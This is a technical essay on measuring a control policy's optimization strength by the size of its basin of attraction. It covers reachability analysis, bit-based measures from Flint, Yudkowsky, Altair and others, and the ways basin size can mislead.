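Backward reachability starts from the target set and finds the states that lead into it under the given policy. In the one-dimensional example with time steps of 0.1, each step multiplies a state near zero by 0.9, so the states that enter |x| ≤ 0.05 in one step are those with |x| ≤ 0.056. Fifty steps of this calculation, using the other formula where the motor is at its limit, give |x| ≤ 0.966. With more steps, the set grows towards the whole basin, (−1, 1).

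When there are disturbances, we need to distinguish states that must reach the target from states that may reach it. Suppose an unknown push between −0.1 and 0.1 acts during each step and moves the state by up to 0.01. States with |x| ≤ 0.044 reach |x| ≤ 0.05 in one step whatever the push, while any state with |x| ≤ 0.067 can reach it with a favourable push.

A tool can usually only approximate these sets, so the direction of the error matters. To prove that a policy succeeds, an evaluator needs an inner bound, which contains only states that are guaranteed to reach the target. An outer bound contains every state that may reach the target, so it can prove that starting states outside it fail, but not that any inside it succeed.

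A neural network generally has no inverse to apply to the target set. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) therefore compute the outer bound by optimization. For each state variable, they find the lowest and highest value among all states whose next state could lie in the target, and these values define a box. They then repeat the calculation using only the states in that box, which gives tighter bounds on the network and a smaller box. On the six-variable attitude-control benchmark, this cut the outer bound's volume by a factor of about 200, equivalent to making it 2.4 times narrower in each direction.

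The paper's most successful method for finding an inner bound samples states from the outer bound and keeps those that reach the target. It fits a box inside the region these states span, then uses forward reachability analysis to compute a set that encloses every state reachable from the box. The box counts as an inner bound only if that set lies entirely within the target. Computing five steps back from the target took about two minutes for a small unicycle policy and about 90 minutes for attitude control.

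Forward and backward analysis can also be combined. Forward analysis tracks the starting states through most of the time steps, and backward analysis covers the last few. If the forward enclosure fits inside the backward inner bound, every starting state reaches the target. On the largest unicycle policy, the combination cut the proof time from 49 minutes to 6. On attitude control, it was 20% to 48% slower than forward analysis alone, depending on the size of the network.

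### The controllable set

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backward from the target without fixing a policy. It finds the controllable set, which contains every start from which some sequence of actions within the motor's limits reaches the target.

The method starts with a function g that is zero or negative in the target set and positive elsewhere. In the one-dimensional example, g(x) = |x| − 0.05. The value V(τ, x) is the lowest g that the best control can reach within time τ from a start at x. The start belongs to the controllable set for that time if V(τ, x) ≤ 0. The value function satisfies

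∂V/∂τ = min(0, min over u of ∇V · f(x, u)), with V(0, x) = g(x)

Scharzenberger and Hays's safety network learned the same equation without the minimum over u. They fixed the control, so their solution described one closed loop. The minimum means that this equation uses the best action at every state.

In the one-dimensional example, the best control pushes towards zero with the motor's full force. The controllable set for a time τ is then

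|x| ≤ 1 − 0.95e^(−τ)

For τ = 5, this gives |x| ≤ 0.994, while the policy u = −2x arrives in time only from |x| ≤ 0.966. The policy is slower because it applies less force near zero. With unlimited time, the controllable set and the policy's basin are both (−1, 1).

If a policy never uses more than half of the motor's force, its basin is (−0.5, 0.5), half of the controllable set. If the motor itself can deliver only half as much force, the controllable set shrinks to (−0.5, 0.5), and the same policy's basin fills it. Comparing the basin with the controllable set therefore shows whether the policy or the motor is the limit. Witty and colleagues had to train extra networks to find out whether their altered Amidar boards were playable, which a controllable set would show directly.

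Much of the literature uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability for safety. The target is then a set of unsafe states, and the controller acts to keep the system out of it while a worst-case disturbance pushes the system towards it. The computed set contains the states from which the controller cannot guarantee that the system will avoid the target.

The equation is usually solved on a grid, which, like the Morse graph, scales poorly with the number of dimensions. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) used a grid of 81 × 81 × 81 points, about 530,000 in all, for a two-aircraft problem with three state variables.

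### Learned solvers and their errors

DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network that estimates V from the time and state. Training reduces the residual, the difference between the two sides of the equation, at randomly drawn times and states. Errors can build up over time, so some later versions also train on estimates from short-horizon planning, as *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes.

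The learned function gives the correct set if the residual is zero everywhere, but training never achieves this. Where the estimate of V is too low, the computed set may include starts from which no control succeeds, and where the estimate is too high, the set may leave out starts from which a good policy would recover. Both errors can occur because DeepReach's training penalizes positive and negative residuals equally.

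A bound on the residual restores the guarantee. In *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) show that if the residual is never larger than δ and the network matches g exactly at τ = 0, the estimate of V is within δτ of the true value. The states where the estimate is at most −δτ then form an inner bound on the controllable set, and those where it is at most δτ form an outer bound. With δ = 0.01 and τ = 5, the estimate can be wrong by up to 0.05. In the one-dimensional example, V is very steep near the edge, so this error moves the edge by less than 0.001. If V were nearly flat there, the same error could move the edge much further.

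Random samples cannot prove such a bound, so Solanki and colleagues alternated between training and using the solver dReal to search for violations, as Chang and colleagues did for Lyapunov functions. Their worked example, a mass that moves along a line, has only two state variables.

Givens and colleagues changed the training so that most remaining errors would be safe states labelled as unsafe. Their method, ConDR, trains the network toward a residual that is negative by a margin ε, which makes V slightly too low and the set of unsafe states slightly too large. They prove that the exact solution with this margin is at most ετ below the true value. A trained network only approximates that solution, so the proof does not cover it. In tests with 3 to 13 state variables, ConDR still labelled fewer unsafe states as safe than DeepReach did.

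Underestimating V is also the safer error when the controllable set serves as an upper limit on a policy's basin, because the computed set is then too large and still contains every starting state from which the policy could succeed.

### Bounds on both sides of the basin

For a given target set, model and motor, the sets are nested:

certified inner region ⊆ basin of the policy ⊆ controllable set

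The inner region can come from a Lyapunov function, forward analysis or a backward inner bound. Random sampling estimates the share of the basin, which lies between the inner region and the controllable set. In the one-dimensional example with starts from [−2, 2], the eight-cell Morse graph certified a share of 0.375 and the controllable set has a share of 0.5, so an evaluator would know before sampling that the basin's share is between these values.

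The order can fail to hold if the calculations make different assumptions. Suppose the evaluator computes the controllable set for a worst-case push of up to 0.2 but simulates the policy without pushes. Countering the push leaves the motor with only 0.8 units of force, so the controllable set shrinks to (−0.8, 0.8), while the simulated basin is still (−1, 1). Both calculations also need the same time limit, because a slow policy may eventually succeed from a starting state that no control could bring to the target within the limit.

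Simulation can also expose errors in the bounds. If even one run starts in the certified region and never reaches the target, or starts outside the controllable set and does reach it, then either the corresponding bound is wrong or the simulator differs from the model used to compute it.

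## How can basin size be turned into a measure of optimization strength?

Most proposed measures of optimization are expressed in bits, and an evaluator can convert basin size into bits in several ways. One is to compare the basin with the target set. Another is to compare the policy's success rate with the rate expected by chance. Scores for the same policy can differ by more than a factor of ten, depending on the method.

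Nobody has settled which is right. The research group Dovetail notes on its wiki page *Defining optimization* (as of March 2026) that there is no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, although people tend to feel they know one when they see it.

### The basin compared with the target

The simplest measure comes from the comments on *The ground of optimization*. A reader suggested replacing Flint's target set with a utility function, which gives every state a number for how good it is. Flint objected that every system would then be an optimizing system, because some utility function always rises along its trajectory. The reader answered with the example of a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe, where nothing happens in response if someone takes the rock out.

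Flint agreed that a rock sitting still is not optimization, and suggested grading a system by how small its target set is compared with its basin. The rock stays wherever anyone puts it, so its target set and basin are the same, and its degree of optimization is zero.

He did not write down a formula. One that fits his description is

log₂(vol B / vol T)

where B is the basin and T is the target set. This size ratio is zero when the two sets are equal, and it rises by one bit each time the basin doubles or the target halves.

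In the one-dimensional example, the policy u = −2x, clipped at ±1, has the basin (−1, 1), which is 2 units long. The target set |x| ≤ 0.05 is 0.1 units long, so the score is log₂(2/0.1), or 4.32 bits. If the motor's limit is ±0.5, the basin is half as long and the score is 3.32 bits.

Flint's definition requires the target to be smaller than the basin by any amount. The size of the difference matters less when the system is also given a score in bits. A system with 1,000,000 states in its basin and 999,999 in its target meets the definition, but it scores less than two millionths of a bit.

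No other property of the closed loop affects the score. Raising the gain from 2 to 10 brings the state back faster and lets the policy withstand a stronger steady push, but it leaves the basin unchanged, so both policies score 4.32 bits. The number of starting states outside the basin doesn't affect the score either.

### The improbability of success

Twelve years before Flint's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a different measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best. The measure is the negative base-2 logarithm of the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. Hitting a one-in-a-million target scores about 20 bits. If someone tosses three coins and wants as many heads as possible, three heads score 3 bits, because only one outcome in eight is as good. Two heads score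 1 bit, because half of all outcomes are at least as good.

Yudkowsky interprets the number as how surprising the result would be if there were no optimization. This requires a probability for each outcome without optimization. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, add these probabilities to the formula as a default distribution p, which may describe what happens if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. An outcome then scores −log₂ of the probability, under p, of doing at least as well. An action can lead to several outcomes, so they score it by the expected number of bits.

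For a policy that either reaches its target set or fails, there are only two cases:

- After a success, only other successes are at least as good. Their default probability is p(T), so the run earns log₂(1/p(T)) bits.
- After a failure, every outcome is at least as good. Their total probability is 1, so the run earns nothing.

If β is the basin share, the expected score is therefore

β × log₂(1/p(T))

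In the one-dimensional example, suppose the starts and the default outcomes are both uniform on [−2, 2], as they would be for a system that stays wherever it starts. The target set fills 2.5% of this region, so each success counts for log₂ 40, or 5.32 bits. The policy with the full motor succeeds from half of the starts and scores 2.66 bits, while the policy with the half-strength motor succeeds from a quarter of them and scores 1.33 bits.

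These numbers depend heavily on the default. If the default were instead the plant running without control for 5 time units, hardly any state would end up near zero by chance, and each success would be worth 12.5 bits.

### Why halving the basin has different effects

Halving the basin takes one bit off the size ratio but half off the expected score. To see why, divide the sizes of the basin and the target by the size of the whole region, which turns the size ratio into

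log₂(1/p(T)) − log₂(1/β)

Both measures start from the 5.32 bits assigned to a success. The size ratio falls by one bit each time β halves, while the expected score is 5.32 bits multiplied by β.

The two measures differ because of failed runs. The size ratio measures how tightly the closed loop gathers the successful starts into the target, and it ignores the rest. The expected score averages over all starts and counts each failure as zero. If the starts come only from the basin (−1, 1), no run fails and both measures give 4.32 bits. If they come from [−4, 4], the size ratio is still 4.32 bits, but the expected score falls to 1.58 bits.

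The size ratio and the expected score can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose one policy recovers from anywhere within 1 of zero but can only hold the state to within 0.05, while another recovers from within 0.5 and holds the state to within 0.005. If each policy's target set is its own holding band, the more precise policy has the higher size ratio, 6.64 bits against 4.32. But it has the lower expected score on [−2, 2], 2.16 bits against 2.66. Which policy is the stronger optimizer depends on whether precision can make up for a narrow range of starts.

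### Starts that are already in the target

The expected score counts starts that already lie inside the target set as full successes for the policy. In the example, a system that never moves would score 0.13 bits, because 2.5% of its starts happen to lie in that set.

Alex Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, avoids this by measuring a change. He uses Yudkowsky's formula for the "absolute optimization" of a single state, and defines "relative optimization" as the final state's absolute optimization minus the starting state's. A run that starts in the target and stays there scores zero, and a run that leaves the target gets a negative score.

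If the starts follow the default distribution, the average relative optimization is

(β − p(T)) × log₂(1/p(T))

This gives 2.53 bits for the full-strength motor and 1.20 bits for the half-strength one. The system that never moves scores zero on both this measure and the size ratio.

Altair's framework works with any ordering of the states, so it can also rank them by how close they are to zero. With the same uniform default, a state at distance |x| from zero has log₂(2/|x|) bits of absolute optimization. While the motor is within its limit, the distance shrinks in proportion to e^(−(k−1)t), where k is the gain, so the policy adds (k − 1)/ln 2 bits per time unit. That is 1.4 bits for a gain of 2 and 13 bits for a gain of 10.

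Altair suggests reserving the term "optimization power" for this rate, by analogy with power in physics. The rate distinguishes two policies that have the same basin. The total number of bits, however, grows without limit as the state approaches zero, so totals are comparable only for runs of equal length.

Because some systems would move up the ordering anyway, Altair also proposes "counterfactual optimization", which is the relative optimization of one run minus the average over a set of starts. With success or failure as the only outcomes, a run with the full motor that starts outside the target scores 2.79 bits if it succeeds and −2.53 bits if it fails. The score averages zero over all the starts in the set for every policy, so it can show which starts a closed loop handles better than usual, but not which of two policies is better.

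To compare policies, an evaluator could instead subtract the average for the same starts without the policy. Without control, almost every start in the target set leaves it within 5 time units, and the average is −0.13 bits. Subtracting this from the policy's average of 2.53 gives 2.66, which is the expected score again. The bits of the starting states are the same with and without the policy, so they cancel, leaving only the bits of the final states.

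### Altair on robustness

Altair treats robustness separately, as how much of the starting state can change before the optimization disappears. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. A "glider gun" is a pattern that keeps sending out small moving shapes called gliders. He proposes flipping each cell in turn, running the game for 1,000 steps, and recording how many gliders are lost. He expected most flips to destroy nearly all the gliders or none, but he had not run the test.

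For continuous systems, he considers using the gradient of the optimization score with respect to the starting state. But he prefers to put a probability distribution over starting states and look at the resulting distribution of scores, because robustness matters when we don't know what will happen.

The one-dimensional example supports his preference. If success and failure are the only outcomes, the gradient is zero at every start except those at the edge of the target set or of the basin. A start at 0.99, which a tiny push could turn into a failure, would then look as robust as a start at 0.5. The distribution of scores does differ between a wide basin and a narrow one, and its average is the relative optimization calculated above. So for a fixed target and default, this version of robustness reduces to the basin share.

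### The smallest disturbance that would do as well

Scott Garrabrant proposed a measure that starts from how much a policy disturbs the world, regardless of any goal. The optimization score is the smallest disturbance of the default distribution that would achieve an expected utility at least as high as the policy's. Extra changes that do not improve the result therefore do not raise the score. If the policy does worse than the default, the score is negative, and its magnitude is the smallest disturbance that would undo the loss.

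The measure of disturbance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. For a target set, the score is

p(T) log₂(p(T)/β) + (1 − p(T)) log₂((1 − p(T))/(1 − β))

provided that β is at least p(T). In the example, this comes to 0.83 bits for the full motor and 0.29 for the half-strength one. Halving the basin removes about two thirds of the score.

This score behaves very differently from the others near a perfect success rate. It is 3.07 bits for a basin share of 0.9, 6.31 bits for 0.99, and infinite for 1, because the divergence is infinite when one distribution gives zero probability to an outcome that is possible under the default. Sampling can therefore never put an upper limit on the score of a very reliable policy. If 1,000 runs all succeed, the 3/N rule gives 95% confidence that the share is at least 0.997, which means a score of at least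 8 bits and possibly far more.

The infinity depends on which distribution comes first in the divergence. With the order reversed, a perfect policy scores 5.32 bits, the same as its expected score, and the two policies in the example score 1.68 and 0.55. Garrabrant's idea does not require a particular measure of disturbance, so an evaluator could choose the reversed order.

### Six conditions for a measure

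In a follow-up essay later in 2023, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to narrow the choice by listing what a good measure should satisfy. Theirs takes three inputs: the default distribution, the distribution that the action produces, and a utility function. They set six formal conditions:

- **Continuity.** Small changes in the inputs cause only small changes in the score.
- **Scaling.** Multiplying every utility by the same positive number does not change the score.
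- **Translation.** Adding the same number to every utility does not change the score.
- **Zero point.** The score is zero if expected utility is the same as under the default.
- **Monotonicity.** Higher expected utility means a higher score.
- **Linearity.** If an action produces one distribution with probability λ and another the rest of the time, its score is the weighted average of their scores.

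The conditions on scaling and translation are needed because these operations change the utility numbers without changing any preference. Altair's early proposal from 2012, adapted to this setting, divides the gain in expected utility by the size of the default expected utility, so translation can change the score. The policy with the full motor scores 19 if a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, but 0.49 if a success is worth 0 and a failure −1, although the preferences are identical.

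They also wanted the measure to be "interesting and not weird". It should give some insight that expected utility does not, and an outcome that never happens should not affect it. Their earlier attempt, *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, failed the second requirement. It replaced the default probability of doing at least as well with the fraction of default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good, with utility measured from the worst outcome. Adding an extremely bad outcome with zero probability could therefore push the score arbitrarily close to zero. For a target set, this version is useless even without such an outcome, because all of the utility comes from successes, so the fraction is always 1 and every policy scores zero.

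### The impossibility result

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel proved that a measure meets all six conditions only if it is the expected value of a utility function with the same preferences, rescaled and shifted so that the default scores zero. In other words, the conditions lead back to expected utility. (The theorem has to leave out utility functions that value all outcomes equally. Otherwise the conditions contradict each other, because scaling any utility function down towards zero would have to leave its score unchanged and also bring it to zero.)

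The proof covers only the six formal conditions. The scale of the new utility function may depend on the default and on the original utilities, and some clever choice of scale might still be interesting. The paper therefore calls the result moderately strong evidence that no measure can satisfy everything on its list.

The result also applies to a measure built on a target set, because a target set amounts to a utility function with two values, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Expected utility is then simply the success rate, which is the basin share β. A score that is linear in β, increases with it and is zero at the default success rate p(T) must have the form

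c × (β − p(T))

where c is positive and does not depend on the policy. For a given target and default, every measure that meets the conditions therefore ranks policies by basin share and also agrees on the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

The choice of c remains open. Setting it to log₂(1/p(T)) gives the average relative optimization, so a score in bits can meet all six conditions for a target set. Bits are useful for comparing targets of different sizes, because reaching a small target scores higher than reaching a large one. Whether this makes the measure interesting is a matter of judgement.

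Each of the other measures breaks one condition. The expected score has the wrong zero point, since it gives the motionless system 0.13 bits. The size ratio and Garrabrant's measure are not linear. For example, if a coin toss before each run decides whether the motor has full or half strength, the success rate is 0.375. The size-ratio formula gives 3.91 bits for that rate, but the average of the scores at full and half strength is 3.82 bits.

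MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel thought the most promising next step was to consider several acts of optimization together. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, required the information from two independent events to be the sum of the information from each. They suggested a similar condition for optimization but had not worked out its form.

One simple test is to take two separate copies of the one-dimensional plant, each with its own full-strength motor, and count a run as a success only if both copies reach their targets. The table gives all scores in bits.

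| Measure | Full motor | Half-strength motor | Two copies, full motors | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size ratio | 4.32 | 3.32 | 8.64 | Linearity |
| Expected score | 2.66 | 1.33 | 2.66 | Zero point |
| Average relative optimization | 2.53 | 1.20 | 2.65 | None |
| Smallest disturbance | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.41 | Linearity |

Only the size ratio adds across the copies. With two copies, a joint success is worth twice as many bits as a single success but happens half as often, so the expected score stays the same. With ten copies, the size ratio is 43.2 bits, but the expected score is 0.05 because only one start in 1,024 succeeds in all ten. An evaluator could score each copy separately and add the results, but most robots do not divide into independent parts.

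When the target and the default are fixed, all four measures rise with the basin share, so an evaluator will rank two policies on the same machine the same way with any of them. The choice of measure matters for the size of the gap between the two scores and for comparisons between different machines or targets.

### Training for a wider basin

If these scores measure something that training can improve, they should rise when a training method aims directly at a larger basin. Mehrjou, Ghavamzadeh and Schölkopf (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Redesign*, tested such a method on a simulated pendulum without friction. Their difficulty was that there is usually no formula for how a change in the policy changes the size of the basin, so ordinary gradient methods have nothing to follow. They used a learned Lyapunov function V as a substitute and alternated between two steps:

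1. With the policy fixed, train V largely as Richards and colleagues did, so that one of its sublevel sets fills as much of the basin as possible.
2. With V fixed, run the policy from starts in and around the set, and adjust it so that V is lower at the end of each run. Runs that end outside the set can have extra weight.

The length of the runs in the second step matters. V is flat at the target, so a run that ends very close to it gives almost no gradient for improving the policy. An unstable run that lasts too long may grow out of control.

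The policy began as an LQR rule whose output passed through a limiter. In the plotted results, the true basin grew at each policy update, and so did the size ratio. Mehrjou and colleagues also compared two ways of estimating the basin in the first step. One was the method of Richards and colleagues, and the other added a term that ties each new V to the previous one. After seven policy updates, the basin filled 27.50% of the test region with the older method and 35.68% with the new one. For a fixed target set, the difference in size ratio depends only on the two basins, so measuring the basin better during training led to a policy whose size ratio was 0.38 bits higher.

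It is less clear that the policy became better at choosing its actions. In this experiment, training could change only the upper and lower limits on the force, and it relaxed them. In the one-dimensional example, raising the limit from 0.5 to 1 adds exactly one bit to the size ratio, and the engineer would describe that as fitting a stronger motor. In a second experiment, the thresholds stayed at ±0.2, but training could change how steeply the force kept rising beyond them. The basins reached 22.11% and 24.86%, a difference of 0.17 bits.

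Mehrjou and colleagues also give conditions under which such a score changes smoothly during training. They prove that a small enough change in the policy changes the basin's volume only slightly, provided that the closed loop is hyperbolic, meaning that small deviations from every resting point grow or shrink at a definite rate. The proof also assumes that every trajectory on the edge of the basin approaches a resting point, which excludes edges with chaotic motion. They therefore recommend limiting how far the policy can move in each update.

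Training a policy for reward does not necessarily raise its score. On the pendulum in *Morse Graphs*, the basin of the LQR policy, a linear rule, was about twice as large as the trained policy's. The LQR policy therefore scores 1.06 bits higher on the size ratio, whatever the target.

Certified regions are a poor substitute for basins in these calculations, because they can grow while the policy stays the same. When Ledesma Martin and Pauli extended their check without retraining the policy, the larger certified area would have added 2.6 bits to the policy's score.

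Sampling the basin at each checkpoint avoids this problem, but small gains take many runs to detect. With 1,000 independent random starts per policy, the 0.38-bit difference in Mehrjou and colleagues' first experiment would be about four times its standard error. The 0.17-bit difference in the second would be about one and a half times its standard error, and raising that ratio to three would take more than 4,000 starts per policy.

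## When does basin size mislead about optimization strength?

Even an exact measurement of a basin can mislead about how strongly a policy optimizes. A large basin may result from the way the evaluator describes the state, from mechanics that would bring the system to the target without any policy, or from a powerful motor. Basin size also doesn't measure how fast the system recovers or whether the policy could control a different machine. Each problem has at least a partial remedy, but fixing one can make another worse.

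### Changing the coordinates

The size ratio, log₂(vol B / vol T), depends on which variables the evaluator records. In the one-dimensional example, the basin (−1, 1) is 20 times as long as the target set |x| ≤ 0.05, which gives 4.32 bits. If a second evaluator records y = x³ for the same runs, the basin still extends from −1 to 1, but the target set becomes |y| ≤ 0.000125. The basin is now 8,000 times as long as the target set, which gives 12.97 bits. Recording the cube root of x instead gives 1.44 bits. The policy, the motor and every trajectory are the same in all three cases.

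A change of units doesn't affect the score, because converting metres to centimetres multiplies both lengths by 100. Coordinates that stretch some parts of the state space more than others can change the score, and can even reverse a ranking. The lopsided motor described earlier has the basin (−0.8, 1.6) and scores 4.58 bits, against 4.32 for the symmetric motor. If the evaluator records e^(−x) instead of x, which squeezes large positive values together, the lopsided motor scores 4.34 and the symmetric one 4.55. A ranking can reverse only when neither basin contains the other, since a basin that contains another is at least as large in any coordinates.

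*Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* argues that calling the basin "larger" than the target set implicitly assumes a uniform probability distribution, and that the comparison should be between probabilities. Probabilities don't depend on coordinates. If the evaluator draws x uniformly from [−2, 2], half of the starts lie in the basin and 2.5% in the target set, a ratio of 20, whether the evaluator records each start as x or x³.

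The evaluator still has to choose the distribution of starting states. If they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 98.8% of them are already in the target set, and the score is only 0.02 bits. As with the basin share, the evaluator should base this choice on the task.

### Adding variables

Suppose the plant has a second variable z that decays by itself, dz/dt = −z, such as the difference between the motor's temperature and the room's. If success also requires |z| ≤ 0.05, and z starts anywhere in [−2, 2], the basin is 40 times as long as the target set along z. The size ratio rises by 5.32 bits, to 9.64. Ten such variables would add 53 bits, even though the policy plays no part in their decay.

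A reader raised this objection in the comments on Flint's essay. One example was a program that repeatedly sets a variable to 0. The size ratio is 8 bits with an 8-bit variable and 64 bits with a 64-bit variable, although the second program's task is no harder. The reader suggested using the simplest description of the system, but suspected that observers would still disagree about which description is simplest.

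A more practical reply is to restrict a variable in the target set only if the task has a requirement for it. Unrestricted variables add nothing to the score, because they enlarge the basin and the target by the same factor.

Comparing policies only on the same task removes much of the remaining problem. The decaying variable adds 5.32 bits to both motors' scores, so the full-strength motor stays exactly one bit ahead of the half-strength one. Recording x³ would increase that lead to three bits, so the evaluator also has to keep the distribution fixed. With comparisons limited to one task, the scores can no longer be used to compare a walking robot with a pole balancer, which was one of the reasons to measure in bits.

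### Systems that need no policy

On the plant dx/dt = −x, the state decays to zero without control. After 5 time units, every start in [−2, 2] is within 0.014 of zero. The basin fills the whole region, and the size ratio is 5.32 bits, one bit more than for the policy u = −2x on the unstable plant. Judged by basin size, a policy that does nothing on the stable plant is therefore a stronger optimizer than one that stabilizes the unstable plant.

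Dovetail's *Defining optimization* lists this case under "attractors as boring optimization". The group tends to accept attractors as optimizers but finds agents more interesting. That may be a sensible way to define optimization, but it doesn't help an evaluator determine what the policy contributed.

The best reply is to compare the policy with a baseline. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) describes using a reference agent, such as one that always takes a null action. That agent's outcomes can serve as the default distribution in Yudkowsky's measure. On dx/dt = −x, the uncontrolled state always reaches the target set, so a success counts as 0 bits. On dx/dt = x, a success still counts as 12.5 bits, because without control only about one start in 5,900 is in the target set after 5 time units.

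These bit counts depend on the run length. On the unstable plant, each extra time unit makes an accidental success rarer and adds 1.44 bits, so a success after 10 time units counts as 19.7 bits.

The bits a policy scores also depend on the baseline. Suppose the reference agent picks a random action between −1 and 1 and holds it for the whole run. On the unstable plant, a success still scores 12.5 bits. On the stable plant, the random action usually pushes the state away from zero, and only 5% of runs end in the target set. A policy that does nothing then scores 4.3 bits merely for not interfering. To measure what the policy adds to the machine, an evaluator should therefore use the null action as the baseline. A random baseline instead measures how much better the policy is than an arbitrary one.

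A baseline can also make a good optimizer look bad. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Daniel Filan imagines playing Go well without knowing that the Go master Shin Jinseo stands behind him, ready to take over if he vanishes or starts to play badly. Without Filan, his side would be more likely to win, yet he is clearly not optimizing to lose. Filan thinks Flint's definition handles the case correctly, though perhaps only against a weaker opponent. A commenter answered that if Filan cared only about his side winning, failing to hand over to Shin was a shortcoming.

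The same problem arises for a robot with a superior backup controller that takes over when the policy is off. The evaluator can avoid it by disabling the backup in the baseline runs.

### The bottle cap

Filan had earlier used a bottle cap to argue against definitions that compare a system with its absence. Under such a definition, a system optimizes for a goal if the goal is achieved better than it would be if the system didn't exist or its parts were scrambled. A bottle cap meets this definition because it keeps in water that would otherwise evaporate and spread through the room, but few people would call it an optimizer. If the bottle holds one litre and the room 30,000, a molecule that stays in the bottle counts as 14.9 bits of optimization against the uncapped baseline.

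By Flint's definition, the cap's basin equals its target set, so its size ratio is zero. Another reader objected that this depends on how one draws the basin, and imagined a one-way cap that lets molecules into the bottle but not out. Every molecule in the room would then end up in the bottle, so the basin would be the whole room and the size ratio would be 14.9 bits. (A real one-way cap would need power, because a passive one would violate the second law of thermodynamics.) Flint's definition is right to treat the two caps differently, because the one-way cap restores a molecule that someone moves outside and the ordinary cap doesn't.

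The size ratio and the baseline therefore go wrong on opposite cases, as the scores in bits show.

| System | Size ratio | Value of a success against no control or no cap |
|---|---|---|
| Policy u = −2x on dx/dt = x + u | 4.32 | 12.5 |
| No policy on dx/dt = −x | 5.32 | 0 |
| Ordinary bottle cap | 0 | 14.9 |

An evaluator can combine the two ideas by counting only starts outside the target set and subtracting the baseline's success rate from the same starts. On the unstable plant, the policy succeeds from 49% of these starts, compared with none without control. On the stable plant, every start reaches the target with or without a policy, so the difference is zero. The difference is also nearly zero for the ordinary cap, since almost no molecule that starts outside ends up inside in either case.

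### How much the mechanics help

A single baseline policy gives only a crude idea of how much the machine itself contributes. In *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, Heim and Spröwitz (2018) measure this contribution before choosing a policy or even a target. They wanted to know how to build legged robots that learn to run more easily.

Their simplest model of a runner is a point mass on a springy leg. The state is the height at the top of each jump, expressed as the share of the body's energy that is potential energy. The action is the angle at which the leg will land. A run fails if the body hits the ground or reverses direction. Heim and Spröwitz simulated one step for each combination of 800 states and 800 actions, then reduced the set of combinations as follows:

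1. Keep every combination that doesn't fail in the next step.
2. Discard any combination that leads to a state from which no remaining combination starts.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

The viability kernel is the set of states from which some sequence of actions avoids failure forever. The combinations of state and action that keep the system in the kernel show how much freedom a policy has there.

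The one-dimensional example shows why the second set matters. If the policy chooses a new action every 0.69 time units, the next state of the unstable plant is 2x + u. Every state from −1 to 1 is viable, but only half of the combinations of x and u in that range keep the next state there. For the stable plant dx/dt = −x + u, all of them do. Random actions would therefore soon drive the unstable plant out of the range, but never the stable one.

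Heim and Spröwitz compared a leg that acts as a linear spring with a two-segment leg whose joint spring gives it nonlinear stiffness. Both legs had the same viability kernel, the set of viable states, so counting those states would have rated them as equal. But the two-segment leg had 36% more viable combinations of state and action. Heim and Spröwitz then allowed for errors in the landing angle and kept only the combinations that stayed safe for every allowed error. The linear leg had none left once errors could exceed 10.75 degrees, while the limit for the two-segment leg was 20 degrees.

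Basins had made the two-segment leg look worse than the set of robust states did. Earlier studies fixed the landing angle and looked for gaits that were stable without active control. The two-segment leg tended to have larger basins at low speeds, but it had no such gaits at higher speeds, which suggested that its advantage disappeared. When Heim and Spröwitz let the landing angle vary from step to step, the set of robust states still shrank at higher speeds, but less drastically than the basins had.

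Tuning the leg stiffness of a simulated one-legged robot with two joints raised the share of viable state-action combinations from 0.08 to 0.23, while the viability kernel stayed nearly the same. A random action in a viable state is therefore nearly three times as likely, on average, to be viable on the tuned robot. If a policy trained on that robot had a wide basin, the easier task would be part of the reason.

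This measure concerns avoiding failure, not reaching a target, so it can't replace a basin measurement. It also needs a joint grid over states and actions. That was practical for the one-legged robot because a built-in controller reduced the problem to two state variables and two actions per jump.

### How much the motor allows

A small basin may be the largest one possible with the available motor. A policy with the half-strength motor scores 3.32 bits, and so does a policy that has the full-strength motor but never uses more than half its force.

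The controllable set contains every starting state from which some admissible control reaches the target. Dividing the basin's size by the size of this set gives 1 for the half-strength motor and 0.5 for the policy that holds back.

The controllable set is hard to compute for most robots, but other policies can provide a lower bound on its size, because a start is controllable if any policy succeeds from it. On the pendulum in *Morse Graphs*, the LQR policy's basin was slightly more than twice as large as the trained policy's, so the trained policy's basin fills at most 48% of the controllable set.

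Division alone would give a perfect score to a policy that does nothing on the stable plant, because both the basin and the controllable set fill the region. The evaluator can correct for this by subtracting the baseline from both:

(β − β₀) / (β_c − β₀)

Here β is the basin share, β₀ is the success rate without control, and β_c is the share of starts in the controllable set. The score is 0 for a policy that does no better than the uncontrolled machine and 1 for one that does as well as the motor allows. On the stable plant, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined because a policy has nothing to add there.

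Normalized basin size better measures how well training used the machine, but raw basin size better measures what the robot can do, since a stronger motor lets it reach its target from more states. Raw size also fits Flint's definition, which concerns the whole system, including the motor.

### What volume leaves out

Two policies can have the same basin and controllable set and still differ greatly. With the full-strength motor, gains of 2 and 10 both give the basin (−1, 1) and a normalized score of 1. Starting at 0.5, the low-gain policy takes 2.3 time units to reach the target set, while the high-gain policy takes 0.67. The high-gain policy also withstands a stronger steady push.

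Basins with the same volume can have edges at very different distances from the target. With two state variables, a square basin 2 units wide and a strip 20 units long and 0.2 wide both have an area of 4. If the target is at the centre, the nearest edge is 1 unit away in the square but only 0.1 in the strip. With many state variables, a small difference in width can produce a huge difference in volume.

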